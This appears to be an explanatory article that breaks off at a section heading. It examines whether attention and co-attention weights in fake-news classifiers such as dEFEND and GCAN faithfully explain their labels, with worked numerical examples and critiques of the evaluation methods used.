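# Attention weights as explanations in classifiers that label content as false

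## How attention and co-attention work, and what makes an explanation faithful

A false-content classifier, often called a fake-news detector in the literature, is a machine-learning model that labels a claim, article or social-media post true or false. Many of these models contain an attention layer, which gives each sentence, word, comment or user a non-negative number called an attention weight. The weights sum to 1. The layer combines the items in those proportions, and the model uses the result to predict the label. The weights are easy to print, and developers often display them as coloured text (an attention map) and present this map as the reason for the label.

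Suppose a classifier labels an article false and colours one sentence dark red. If the writer complains, the editor needs to know whether the article would have passed without that sentence. The colour alone can't show this, because it represents a number from the middle of the computation rather than the sentence's effect on the final label.

Research on false content often uses attention weights as explanations. *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) describes a detector, dEFEND, that gave an off-topic reader comment a weight of 0.0080, lower than the weight of a comment that helped explain why the news was fake. *EMIF* (2024) claims that its detector is interpretable because of its weights on news sentences and comments. The survey *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (2020) already treated attention maps as a familiar form of explanation, and *Beyond Disinformation*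 (2026), a review of research on misrepresentation, still lists attention among the ways to see which features separate real content from fake. However, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* had already warned in 2021 that attention may not reflect a model's decision closely enough to justify a verdict. Most of the experiments behind such warnings used sentiment, topic and medical text, so their results apply to false-content classifiers only by analogy.

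### One attention layer, step by step

The usual form of the attention layer comes from *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014), which introduced it for translating English into French. The system produced the French sentence one word at a time and computed a new set of weights over the English words for each French word. A classifier outputs only a label, so it can use a single set of weights.

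An encoder, the part of the model that turns words into vectors, first produces a vector $h_i$ for each item $i$. A small scoring function, which the model learns in training, assigns each vector a score $e_i$. The softmax function converts the scores into weights, and the layer adds up the vectors in those proportions:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

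In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe a classifier's remaining step. The model multiplies the mixed vector $c$ by a learned vector $\theta$ and passes the result through an output function $\sigma$, which yields a probability when there are two labels.

If an article has three sentences with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Only the gaps between scores matter, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three weights. Since the weights must sum to 1, some sentence always has the highest weight or ties for it, even in a dull and accurate article that the classifier labels true.

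The weights are multipliers, and their effect depends on what they multiply. The score for the label "false" is $\theta \cdot c$, which equals the sum of $\alpha_i(\theta \cdot h_i)$ over the sentences. With invented values for $\theta \cdot h_i$, the same article might look like this:

| Sentence | Weight $\alpha_i$ | $\theta \cdot h_i$ | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 |
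| 2 | 0.245 | 3.0 | 0.734 |
| 3 | 0.090 | −1.0 | −0.090 |

The contributions add up to 0.711, which $\sigma$ turns into a probability of 0.67 that the article is false. Sentence 1 has two thirds of the weight but contributes less than a tenth of the score. Sentence 3 lowers the score, moving the result toward "true", which an attention map cannot show because attention weights are never negative. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), a study of models that detect fake speech, draws the same distinction for attention between two inputs: the weights determine how information is mixed into the model's combined vector, which differs from how much each source contributes to the decision.

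### Why a weight on position i is not a weight on word i

The vector $h_i$ usually holds information about more than word $i$. Bahdanau and colleagues used a bidirectional recurrent encoder, in which one network reads the sentence from left to right and another reads it from right to left. Each network updates its state at every word, and $h_i$ joins the two states at position $i$. They note that each vector contains information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around $i$. In "officials did not find any link", the vector at "link" can already carry the effect of "not". A reader who sees "link" coloured in an attention map therefore cannot tell whether the colour reflects the negation.

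Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, make this point about sentiment, topic and medical classifiers with recurrent encoders, where the weight applies to the word in its context. They also suspect that training a model to predict a label can weaken the link between the vector $h_i$ and its word, because nothing in the training rewards preserving the original word in $h_i$, and information that doesn't help predict the label can be lost.

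A designer can avoid the mixing by applying attention directly to word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent single words before any encoder runs. Liu, Greene and Dong (2022), in *A Novel Perspective to Look At Attention*, did this in a classifier that sorts news by topic, so each first-layer weight multiplies the vector for one word. On their larger-vocabulary dataset, the version with fixed embeddings reached 79.75% accuracy, against 82.82% for a version that took its vectors from a pre-trained language model, which adjusts every word's vector to its context. Liu and colleagues concede that the more accurate version is harder to interpret.

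Attention weights were first accepted as explanations in translation, where a bilingual reader can check them. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for four sentences and found, for example, that the French "zone" lined up with the English "Area" although the word order differs. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, called attention an important way to explain neural models, at least for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarisation. Three years later, Jain and Wallace quoted that remark as the common view but left out the qualification. The qualification matters for classifiers that label content as false, because their output is a single label, with no sequence of words to align with the article.

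### Co-attention: weights on two inputs at once

An article often comes with reader comments, and a comment that disputes a particular sentence is useful evidence about that sentence. Co-attention can use such pairings. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced it under that name in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*, for models that answer questions about pictures. Earlier models for the task put weights only on regions of the picture. Lu and colleagues also put weights on the words of the question, and let each input help set the weights on the other.

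The affinity matrix links the two inputs. It is a table of learned similarity scores between every item of one and every item of the other. Lu and colleagues compute it as $C = \tanh(Q^\top W_b V)$, where $Q$ holds the word vectors, $V$ the region vectors and $W_b$ learned parameters. The tanh keeps every score between −1 and 1. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the affinity of word $i$ with region $j$ (*Survey of Visual Question Answering*, 2017).

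For an article of three sentences with two comments, an invented affinity matrix might read:

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Sentence 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The simplest way to turn this table into weights, which Lu and colleagues mention, is to score each item by its highest affinity. The sentences then score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, and a softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.225, 0.500 and 0.275. The comments score 0.9 and 0.2, which gives weights of 0.668 and 0.332. Lu and colleagues got better results by feeding the whole table into further learned layers, and the detectors that use co-attention on articles and comments do the same. Either way, each input becomes a weighted sum of its own vectors, and the answer or label depends on both sums.

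Deleting comment 1 from the small table changes the sentence weights to 0.301, 0.367 and 0.332, even though the article stays the same. So a sentence may be highlighted in the map because of a comment. The 0.9 means only that sentence 2 and comment 1 match in some way that was useful in training. The comment might dispute the sentence or confirm it, and later layers determine whether the pair counts toward "false" or "true".

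Lu and colleagues described their maps as interpretable based on selected pictures, including some failures. They also tested whether the layer was useful by replacing the weights at the level of the whole question with equal weights and retraining, which lowered accuracy on their validation data from 57.0% to 55.3%. This is good evidence that attention helps the model on average, but it doesn't show whether the map for a given picture explains the model's answer. An editor with one disputed article needs to know whether the attention weights explain the label on that article.

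### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Imagine a classifier that labels one website's articles false because the site's name appears in the by-line, while its attention map highlights the most lurid sentence. An editor finds the map convincing, but it is wrong about the model, and when the site publishes an accurate report, the editor will not know why the classifier labels it false. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not match the model's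 reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case, since the judge acts on the explanation.

A map that helps people make better decisions isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps, and their decisions would improve, even though every map would misrepresent what the model used.

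People can prefer attention maps that are poor guides to which words influence a model's output. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people compared maps from models with trained and non-trained attention in about 700 judgements. They preferred the trained attention 34.7% of the time and the non-trained attention 18.0%, and the rest were draws. But using the trained weights to find the word with the most influence on the output took about 17 probes on average, which was worse than the study's random baseline.

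Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should not test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, or by comparing it with passages people have marked as the correct evidence, because both procedures measure plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder, who set out to make attention more faithful, break this rule. They define weights as faithful when they fall mostly on words a human reader would judge relevant to the decision. By that definition, the classifier that labels content false because of its website would have faithful weights if they fell mostly on the lurid sentence.

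They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the model, so someone can always find an input on which the two differ, and one counter-example is little evidence of how often the explanation misleads. They want faithfulness graded by model, task and kind of input. The 2026 anti-spoofing study supports this. In a test that intervened on the model, the same attention mechanism tracked causal contribution on PA, one of two standard test conditions for fake speech (correlation 0.62, p = 0.03), but showed no such relation on the other, LA (−0.28, p = 0.35). A test on movie reviews is therefore weak evidence about a fake-news detector, whatever the result.

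### Gradients, leave-one-out and erasure

If human opinion cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to check it against the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a map as a claim that some parts of the input matter more to the decision than others. Researchers test that claim by computing importance another way or by changing the input.

Gradient-based importance measures how fast the output changes when an input item changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to images in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They took the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel and treated the size of that derivative as the pixel's influence, reasoning that the model behaves roughly like a linear function near any one image. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) applied the method to word embeddings.

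*Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (2018) took the derivative with respect to the attention scores. Its model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using a word-by-word table much like an affinity matrix. Displaying the attention alone revealed little about the decision, while the derivatives highlighted different word pairs for each label. The evidence is a handful of pictures, but the setup is closer to co-attention than most tests on single texts are.

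Leave-one-out importance is the change in a model's output when one item is removed. Jain and Wallace remove a word, rerun the model and record the absolute change in the predicted probabilities. In the three-sentence article above, assume that removing a sentence doesn't change the vectors or scores of the other two. The softmax then divides all the weight between those two. Removing sentence 1 raises the probability of "false" from 0.67 to 0.87, and removing sentence 3 raises it to 0.71. Removing sentence 2 lowers it to 0.49, which changes the predicted label. This change is called a decision flip.

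The sizes of these changes are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.04, in the same order as the attention weights, so a comparison that ignores direction would find that the map ranks the sentences correctly. Yet removing the sentence in dark red makes the classifier more confident that the article is false, because that sentence had been drawing weight away from sentence 2. Gradient-based importance would not reveal the problem here. With the weights held fixed, the derivative with respect to each $h_i$ is $\alpha_i\theta$, so its size is proportional to the attention weight. The editor's question depends on the direction of each change, so only a signed measure can answer it.

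An erasure test generalises leave-one-out by removing an item or a group of items and measuring how the output changes. Li and colleagues erased words from the inputs of sentiment classifiers and found that some had negative importance, meaning the model did better without them. One was "bonehead" in a sentence that praised a film as the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer. The researchers also trained a second program to search for the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision. Their importance score tracks the probability of the correct label, which is useful for studying errors. To explain a false-content classifier's verdict, the score should instead track the probability of the label the classifier gave, even if that label is wrong.

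Deleting almost any part of an input changes the output a little, so the size of a change needs a comparison. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated images, compares each explanation map with three trivial control maps made without using the detector. A map passes if erasing the regions it highlights changes the detector's score more than erasing those highlighted by the strongest control, and the interval for the difference stays above zero. The same rule could apply to a false-content classifier's map, with randomly chosen sentences as one control.

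Even a careful erasure test depends on whether it removes the highlighted items or everything else. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted label's probability when the highlighted items are removed, and a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted items are kept, and a smaller drop is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the two measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Repetition alone can cause this. If an article makes the same false claim in two sentences, either one may be enough for the label. A map that highlights only one of them then does well on sufficiency, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because the other sentence still supports the label when the highlighted one is deleted. A map that highlights a minor detail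 that isn't repeated can then score better on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency.

Deleting a sentence can also leave a text unlike anything in the training data, which Shanklin and colleagues list among the known problems of such evaluations. Part of the change in output may then come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the sentence's content.

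## The dEFEND detector and its weights on sentences and comments

dEFEND, the detector that gave an off-topic reader comment a weight of 0.0080, labels a news article with the help of the replies people posted about it on Twitter. Shu, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *dEFEND*, designed it to output a label and two rankings, one of the article's sentences and one of the comments. The rankings are attention weights sorted from highest to lowest, and the top few entries serve as the explanation.

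The paper uses "explanation" in two senses. The abstract first refers to explaining why a piece of news "is detected as fake", which is about the classifier's behavior, and then to comments that explain why the news *is* fake. The formal definitions follow the second sense. A sentence is explainable to the degree that it is worth fact-checking, and a comment to the degree that it shows whether users believe the article's main claims. Neither definition mentions the classifier's output, so a comment can be an excellent explanation under them even if the label would have been the same without it.

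### From words to sentence and comment vectors

dEFEND's encoder consists of gated recurrent units (GRUs), a kind of recurrent network that keeps information from earlier words for longer than a plain one does. A bidirectional pair of them reads each sentence and produces a vector $h_t^i$ of length $2d$ for word $t$ of sentence $i$, where $d$ is the size of one GRU's state. An attention layer then mixes the word vectors into a sentence vector $v_i$:

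$$u_t^i = \tanh(W_w h_t^i + b_w), \qquad \alpha_t^i = \frac{\exp(u_t^i \cdot u_w)}{\sum_k \exp(u_k^i \cdot u_w)}, \qquad v_i = \sum_t \alpha_t^i h_t^i$$

Here $W_w$ and $b_w$ are a learned matrix and offset. The learned vector $u_w$ is the same for every sentence. A word gets a high weight $\alpha_t^i$ when its transformed vector $u_t^i$ points in a similar direction to $u_w$.

A second pair of GRUs runs over the $N$ sentence vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$ and produces the final vectors $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each of which also carries information from neighbouring sentences. Comments go through a simpler process, with no network running across them. They have their own word encoder and word attention, with weights $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$, which produce a vector $c_j$ for comment $j$.

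This difference affects how to read the two rankings. A weight on a sentence applies to the sentence in its context, as a weight on a word does in a recurrent encoder. A weight on a comment at least applies to the text shown beside it, because the comment's vector depends only on the comment's own words.

### How sentences and comments set each other's weights

The co-attention layer follows the equations that Lu and colleagues wrote for pictures and questions, with sentences and comments in their place. Let $S$ be the matrix whose columns are the $N$ sentence vectors and $C$ the matrix whose columns are the $T$ comment vectors. The affinity matrix is

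$$F = \tanh(C^\top W_l S)$$

where $W_l$ is a learned matrix of size $2d \times 2d$. $F$ has one row per comment and one column per sentence, so $F_{ji}$ is the affinity of comment $j$ with sentence $i$. The model feeds this table into two further layers:

$$H^s = \tanh\big(W_s S + (W_c C)F\big), \qquad H^c = \tanh\big(W_c C + (W_s S)F^\top\big)$$

$$a^s = \mathrm{softmax}(w_{hs}^\top H^s), \qquad a^c = \mathrm{softmax}(w_{hc}^\top H^c)$$

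The learned matrices $W_s$ and $W_c$ convert sentence and comment vectors to a common length $k$. $H^s$ has one column per sentence, and $H^c$ has one per comment. The learned vectors $w_{hs}$ and $w_{hc}$ reduce each column to a single score. The softmax then turns the scores into the sentence weights $a^s$ and the comment weights $a^c$, which dEFEND uses to rank the sentences and comments.

The last two steps are short:

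$$\hat{s} = \sum_i a_i^s s_i, \qquad \hat{c} = \sum_j a_j^c c_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big([\hat{s}, \hat{c}]\,W_f + b_f\big)$$

The model concatenates the sentence summary $\hat{s}$ and the comment summary $\hat{c}$, multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_f$ and adds an offset $b_f$. A softmax then gives two probabilities, $\hat{y}_0$ for real and $\hat{y}_1$ for fake. Because the classifier is linear up to the softmax, a researcher could split its score before that step exactly into a signed contribution from each sentence and comment, but dEFEND displays only the attention weights.

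In the equations, a comment affects the label in two ways. It contributes to $\hat{c}$ in proportion to its attention weight $a_j^c$. It also contributes to $H^s$, which helps set the sentence weights, but there the affinities scale its influence and $a_j^c$ is not used.

The affinities invented above for three sentences and two comments can illustrate this. To keep the arithmetic small, let $k = 1$, so that every product is a single number. Let $W_s$ turn the sentences into 0.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and let $W_c$ turn the comments into 1.0 and 0.4. With $w_{hs} = 2$ and $w_{hc} = -2$, comment 1 gets a weight of 0.292 and comment 2 gets 0.708. Deleting each in turn changes the sentence weights as follows:

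| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comments present | 0.200 | 0.679 | 0.121 |
| Without comment 1 (weight 0.292) | 0.301 | 0.577 | 0.122 |
| Without comment 2 (weight 0.708) | 0.207 | 0.678 | 0.115 |

The comment with the lower weight causes nearly all of the attention to sentence 2. A reader of dEFEND's comment ranking would see comment 2 at the top and could not tell this from the ranking. The numbers are made up, and a trained model may behave better, but nothing in the architecture prevents this mismatch.

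Training adjusts all these parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. (The printed formula, $-y\log\hat{y}_1 - (1-y)\log(1-\hat{y}_0)$ with $y=1$ for fake, must contain an error. The two probabilities sum to 1, so $1-\hat{y}_0$ equals $\hat{y}_1$, and the loss would be lowest when the model called everything fake. The second logarithm should presumably be of $\hat{y}_0$. *Explainable Fake News Detection*, a book chapter that restates the model, repeats the error.) The loss has no term for explanation. Shu and colleagues had no examples of good explanatory comments to train on, and they reason that sentences and comments that explain well should also help detection. That may often be true, but reading the rankings as explanations requires the converse, that whatever helps detection also explains, and a by-line can help detection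 without explaining anything.

### Data and accuracy

The articles come from FakeNewsNet, a repository with two parts. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (*FakeNewsNet*) took political stories and their labels from PolitiFact, where journalists and experts check claims. For celebrity news they used GossipCop, which rates stories from 0 to 10, and counted everything below 5 as fake. Nearly 90% of GossipCop's stories fall below 5, so the researchers collected true stories from the entertainment site E! Online and treated every article there as true.

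In the celebrity data, the label and the publisher largely coincide. A classifier could score well by recognising how E! Online writes, and an editor looking at highlighted sentences about a wedding or a divorce would not be able to tell. PolitiFact's true stories come from more than one outlet, so the shortcut is less obvious there.

Shu and colleagues kept only stories with at least three comments. That left 415 PolitiFact stories (270 fake) with 89,999 comments, and 5,816 GossipCop stories (2,230 fake) with 231,269 comments. They trained on a random 75% of the stories, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over five such splits. The table gives the accuracy of dEFEND and three of the seven classifiers they compared it with. The bottom row is calculated from the label counts.

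| Classifier | Input | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|---|
| dEFEND | Article and comments | 0.904 | 0.808 |
| HPA-BLSTM | Comments | 0.846 | 0.753 |
| HAN | Article | 0.837 | 0.742 |
| CSI | Article and comments | 0.827 | 0.772 |
| Always the commoner label | None | 0.651 | 0.617 |

HAN and HPA-BLSTM also have attention weights, on sentences and comments respectively, and the explanation tests below compare them with dEFEND. dEFEND leads on PolitiFact, but its margin of 0.058 over HPA-BLSTM amounts to only about six articles per test split, since each split holds a quarter of the 415 articles, or about 104.

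Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, reran dEFEND on claims paired with unchecked reports from the web. On a dataset with six labels, from "pants on fire" to "true", its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 17.51%, below the 20.79% of an ordinary recurrent network. On a dataset with three labels, dEFEND scored higher than that network, 44.07% against 40.39%. These results suggest that the benefit of dEFEND's attention layers depends on the data, but they don't contradict the original results, because dEFEND was designed for a different task and different inputs.

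### What an ablation can establish

Shu and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they trained three reduced versions of dEFEND and compared their accuracy with the full model's. The first version had no comments, and the second had no article text. The third kept both inputs but replaced the co-attention with separate self-attention layers, so that sentences no longer influenced the weights on comments, and comments no longer influenced the weights on sentences.

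All three versions did worse than the full model. Without the article, F1 fell by 4.2% and accuracy by 6.6% on PolitiFact, and on GossipCop they fell by 18.2% and 6.8%. For the version without co-attention, the paper shows the loss in a bar chart and states only that performance dropped. The two versions with a missing input also average their remaining sentence or comment vectors instead of weighting them, so each comparison removes both an input and an attention layer. The co-attention comparison is cleaner, but it compares one kind of attention with another. It is therefore evidence that letting the two inputs interact helps, but little evidence about whether attention weights as such are needed.

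Suppose the full model labels 90 of 100 test articles correctly and the version without co-attention labels 87 correctly. The three extra correct labels justify including the layer, but an editor can't tell from them which sentence mattered in article 12, which both versions called fake. Both versions may have relied on the same phrase in the opening line, even though the full model gave its largest weight to a later sentence. The ablation result would be the same whether or not the weights on article 12 reflected what drove the decision.

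*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* found that every explainable system it surveyed explains individual predictions, not the model as a whole. An average over a test set is the wrong kind of evidence for an explanation of a single prediction. A faithfulness test keeps the trained model fixed, changes something in one article's input or attention weights, and records the effect on that article's label. An ablation replaces the original model with a newly trained one that has different parameters.

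### Two tests of the rankings

Shu and colleagues evaluated dEFEND's explanations separately from its accuracy, which many papers on attention-based detectors don't attempt. They tested the sentence ranking by computer and the comment ranking with paid workers.

To evaluate how dEFEND ranked sentences, Shu and colleagues used ClaimBuster, a program that scores how much a sentence deserves fact-checking, from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on tens of thousands of human-labelled sentences from American election debates. Shu and colleagues treated ClaimBuster's top 5 or top 10 sentences in each article as the correct answer. They measured how well dEFEND's top sentences matched them using mean average precision, which gives more credit for matches near the top of the list. On both datasets, dEFEND scored higher than HAN, and HAN scored higher than a random ranking.

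They also relaxed the matching so that a sentence counts if it lies within $n$ places of one of ClaimBuster's choices. With $n = 1$, dEFEND's score on PolitiFact rose above 0.8. That allowance is generous, since in an article of 20 sentences, five choices spaced three apart would make 15 sentences count as hits. The comparison with the random ranking is therefore more informative than the score.

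ClaimBuster uses only the sentences, so its ranking is the same whichever detector it is compared with. Suppose two detectors label the same article fake, one because of a false statistic in the third sentence and the other because of angry replies. A faithful explanation of the first should point to the third sentence, and a faithful explanation of the second should give the sentences little importance. Yet both explanations would be scored against the same ClaimBuster ranking. A detector that displayed this ranking as its explanation would get a perfect score, however it had reached its label. ClaimBuster was also trained on presidential debates, so it is an odd choice for deciding which sentences in GossipCop's celebrity gossip are worth checking.

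Shu and colleagues tested the comment ranking on 50 fake stories with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers were in the United States and had approval rates above 95%. The researchers dropped articles shorter than 50 words and showed only the first 500 words of very long ones. For each story, three workers saw the five comments that dEFEND weighted highest and the five that HPA-BLSTM weighted highest, with the two lists in random positions, and picked the list that gave the better explanation.

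The paper reports that dEFEND's list won 98 of the 150 votes, but its breakdown by story adds up to 89. In that breakdown, dEFEND won 14 stories 3–0 and 18 stories 2–1, and lost 11 stories 2–1 and 7 stories 3–0. dEFEND won most of the votes by either total (65% or 59%), and it won the majority on 32 of the 50 stories. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would give 32 or more heads about 3% of the time.

In a second task, workers rated each comment from 0 ("not explainable at all") to 4 ("highly explainable"), which produced 750 ratings for each detector. Two measures, NDCG and Precision@5, summarise the ratings. NDCG compares a list's order with the best possible order according to the ratings, so placing a highly rated comment low reduces the score. Precision@5 is the share of the top five comments that count as relevant.

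| | dEFEND | HPA-BLSTM | Stories where dEFEND scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean NDCG | 0.71 | 0.55 | 38 of 50 |
| Mean Precision@5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 35 of 50 (7 ties) |

These margins are larger than those in the vote, and they hold across most stories. dEFEND is better than HPA-BLSTM at finding comments that people think explain why a story is false. One likely reason is that dEFEND's affinity matrix compares each comment with the article, while HPA-BLSTM uses only the comments. On-topic comments would then rise in dEFEND's ranking, and a worker who has just read the article will tend to prefer them. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the rival models were not designed to find explanatory comments.

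The workers judged comments against the story without knowing how dEFEND arrived at its label. They would have given the same ratings if a person had chosen the same five comments by hand. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, these ratings measure plausibility, as does the comparison with ClaimBuster, a program trained on coders' judgements. Neither test involves deleting a comment, removing a sentence or altering a weight to see whether the label changes. Later work has taken the same approach. Yang and colleagues score explanations by human ratings and by their word overlap with fact-checkers' written justifications.

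### The comments on the Iran-deal story

The paper's worked example is a false story that the Obama administration, while negotiating the nuclear deal with Iran, gave American citizenship to 2,500 Iranians. Shu and colleagues print four of the comments with their weights:

| Comment | Weight |
|---|---|
| The president has no power to grant citizenship, which would take an act of Congress | 0.0160 |
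| Aren't graft and payoffs normally an offence, even for an ex-president? | 0.0086 |
| "Walkaway from their" | 0.0080 |
| Wow, this is frightening, where will it end? | 0.0051 |

They correctly point out that the top comment explains exactly why the claim about citizenship is false, and that the comment about graft outranks the irrelevant fragment. The first result is impressive because the model had no labels marking which comments were good rebuttals.

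The sizes of the weights are less encouraging, because even the top-ranked comment has a weight of only 0.0160. The highest of $T$ weights that sum to 1 must be at least $1/T$, so the story had at least 63 comments. It may have had many more, as the average for PolitiFact stories is 217. With 217 comments, an equal share would be 0.0046, and the top comment would have about three and a half times that. That would be a clear preference, but the other comments still account for 98.4% of the weight in the comment summary $\hat{c}$.

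The effect of deleting the top comment on that summary follows from the equations. If the article stays the same, the other comments keep their scores, because each comment's score depends on its own words and on the sentences. The softmax only rescales their weights. With $a = 0.0160$ and $c_{\text{top}}$ as the vector of the deleted comment, the new summary is

$$\hat{c}\,' = \frac{\hat{c} - a\,c_{\text{top}}}{1-a}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{c}\,' - \hat{c} = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(\hat{c} - c_{\text{top}}) = 0.0163\,(\hat{c} - c_{\text{top}})$$

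Deleting the comment moves the summary by 1.6% of the distance between them. The outputs of a standard GRU lie between −1 and 1, so no coordinate of the summary can change by more than about 0.033. That could flip a label that was already close to the decision threshold, but it would be surprising if it flipped a confident prediction. The comment also affects the prediction through the weights on the sentences. This effect could be larger, and the printed weight gives no information about it.

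Shu and colleagues compare the comment about graft, which has a weight of 0.0086, with the stray fragment, which has a weight of 0.0080. The difference of 0.0006 is weak support for the statement that the model selected the comment about graft as a more important feature. The fragment also has a higher weight than the frightened comment, which, unlike the fragment, responds to the story.

Two of these commenters appear to believe the story. The one who asks about graft takes the payoff for granted, and the frightened one expects worse to come. If the classifier had learned to treat readers' belief as a sign of truth, these comments would push the label towards "real". It might equally have learned that fabricated stories attract alarmed, credulous replies, and then the comments would push the label towards "fake". An attention weight has no sign, so it doesn't show which way a comment pushed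 the label. Calling the comment about graft an explanation of the label "fake" therefore assumes that it pushed towards "fake", which the example doesn't show.

Cui, Shu and colleagues (2019) describe how the public version of dEFEND showed such weights to users. A visitor entered a headline or the address of a tweet and received a score between 0 and 1 for the story, a table of its sentences with "explainable scores", and the five comments with the highest scores. The sentence and comment scores are the attention weights. The researchers describe the displayed sentences and comments as arguments that support the detection result, and tell users that a higher sentence score means a greater chance of factual claims worth checking. That description fits ClaimBuster's scores because ClaimBuster was trained on coders' labels to produce them, but dEFEND's weights had no such training. If the Iran-deal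 story were displayed this way, the five comments could hold at most 8% of the comment weight, and a visitor would have no reason to suspect that the other comments held at least 92%.

### The case for built-in explanations

Shu and colleagues distinguish intrinsic explainability, where the explanation is part of the model's structure, from post-hoc explainability, where a second model explains the first. They classify dEFEND as intrinsically explainable, and the argument for this has some merit. A second model can be wrong about the first, whereas dEFEND multiplies its sentence and comment vectors by the attention weights on the way to the label. A comment with a weight of almost zero therefore contributes almost nothing to $\hat{c}$. The classifier computes the weights in the same pass as the prediction, so they require no extra computation and stay current when someone retrains it.

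Cui and colleagues add that explanations should make sense to the public. They consider methods that approximate a classifier's decision boundary unsuitable for this, whereas anyone can follow a reply such as "Where did Pence say this?" A fact-checker looking for leads may need only an explanation she can understand. She can use the comment about the powers of the president to decide what to look up, whether or not it influenced the classifier.

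The argument proves less about the label, because something can be part of a computation and still have little effect on its result, as the top comment's 1.6% illustrates. The choice between built-in weights and a second model also leaves out the simplest alternative, deleting a comment and running the same classifier again. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", and that explanations from models designed to be interpretable need the same tests as any others. They cite attention as a mechanism that researchers had accepted as interpretable by design before experiments cast doubt on it.

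Those tests have limits too. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, notes that no one can observe a model's decision process directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. A deletion test might therefore also mislead. But Shu and colleagues report no such proxy for dEFEND, and others have adopted the design without one. *EMIF*, five years later, calls co-attention a widely adopted technique in fake-news detection and computes the weights on sentences and comments in the same way.

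## GCAN and later detectors with weights on words, retweeters and entities

dEFEND needs comments, but most people who pass on a story simply share it. Lu and Li (2020), in *GCAN*, designed a detector for this situation. GCAN labels a tweet true or fake from its words and from the profiles of the accounts that retweeted it, and its attention weights fall on words and retweeters. The resulting explanation points at people. Lu and Li call the highlighted accounts suspicious, and they suggest that platforms or government agencies may want to inspect them. A misleading weight on a comment costs a fact-checker some time, whereas a misleading weight on an account could bring suspicion on someone who had no effect on the label.

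### Two co-attention blocks

GCAN describes each retweeter with ten numbers. They cover the lengths of the user's self-description and screen name, the numbers of followers, accounts followed and posts, the account's age, whether it is verified, whether it allows location data, the delay before the retweet, and the number of steps between the user and the original tweet, but not what the user thought of the tweet.

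A GRU reads the tweet's words in order. The model processes the retweeters' profiles in three ways. Another GRU reads them in the order of the retweets, and the model averages its states into a vector $h$. A convolution over the same sequence produces one vector for every three consecutive retweeters. A graph connects each retweeter to all the others, with stronger links between similar profiles, and two graph layers replace each profile with a mixture of all the profiles.

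One co-attention block pairs the tweet's words with the graph vectors, and the other pairs them with the windows of three retweeters. Both follow dEFEND's equations, with words in place of sentences and retweeters in place of comments. The model then joins five vectors and computes the label from them:

| Vector | What it averages | Weights | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\hat{s}_1$ | Words of the tweet | From the graph block | No |
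| $\hat{g}$ | Graph vectors of the retweeters | From the graph block | No |
| $\hat{s}_2$ | Words of the tweet | From the window block | Yes |
| $\hat{c}$ | Windows of three retweeters | From the window block | Yes |
| $h$ | GRU states of the retweeters | Equal | No |

### Accuracy, and a rerun of dEFEND without comments

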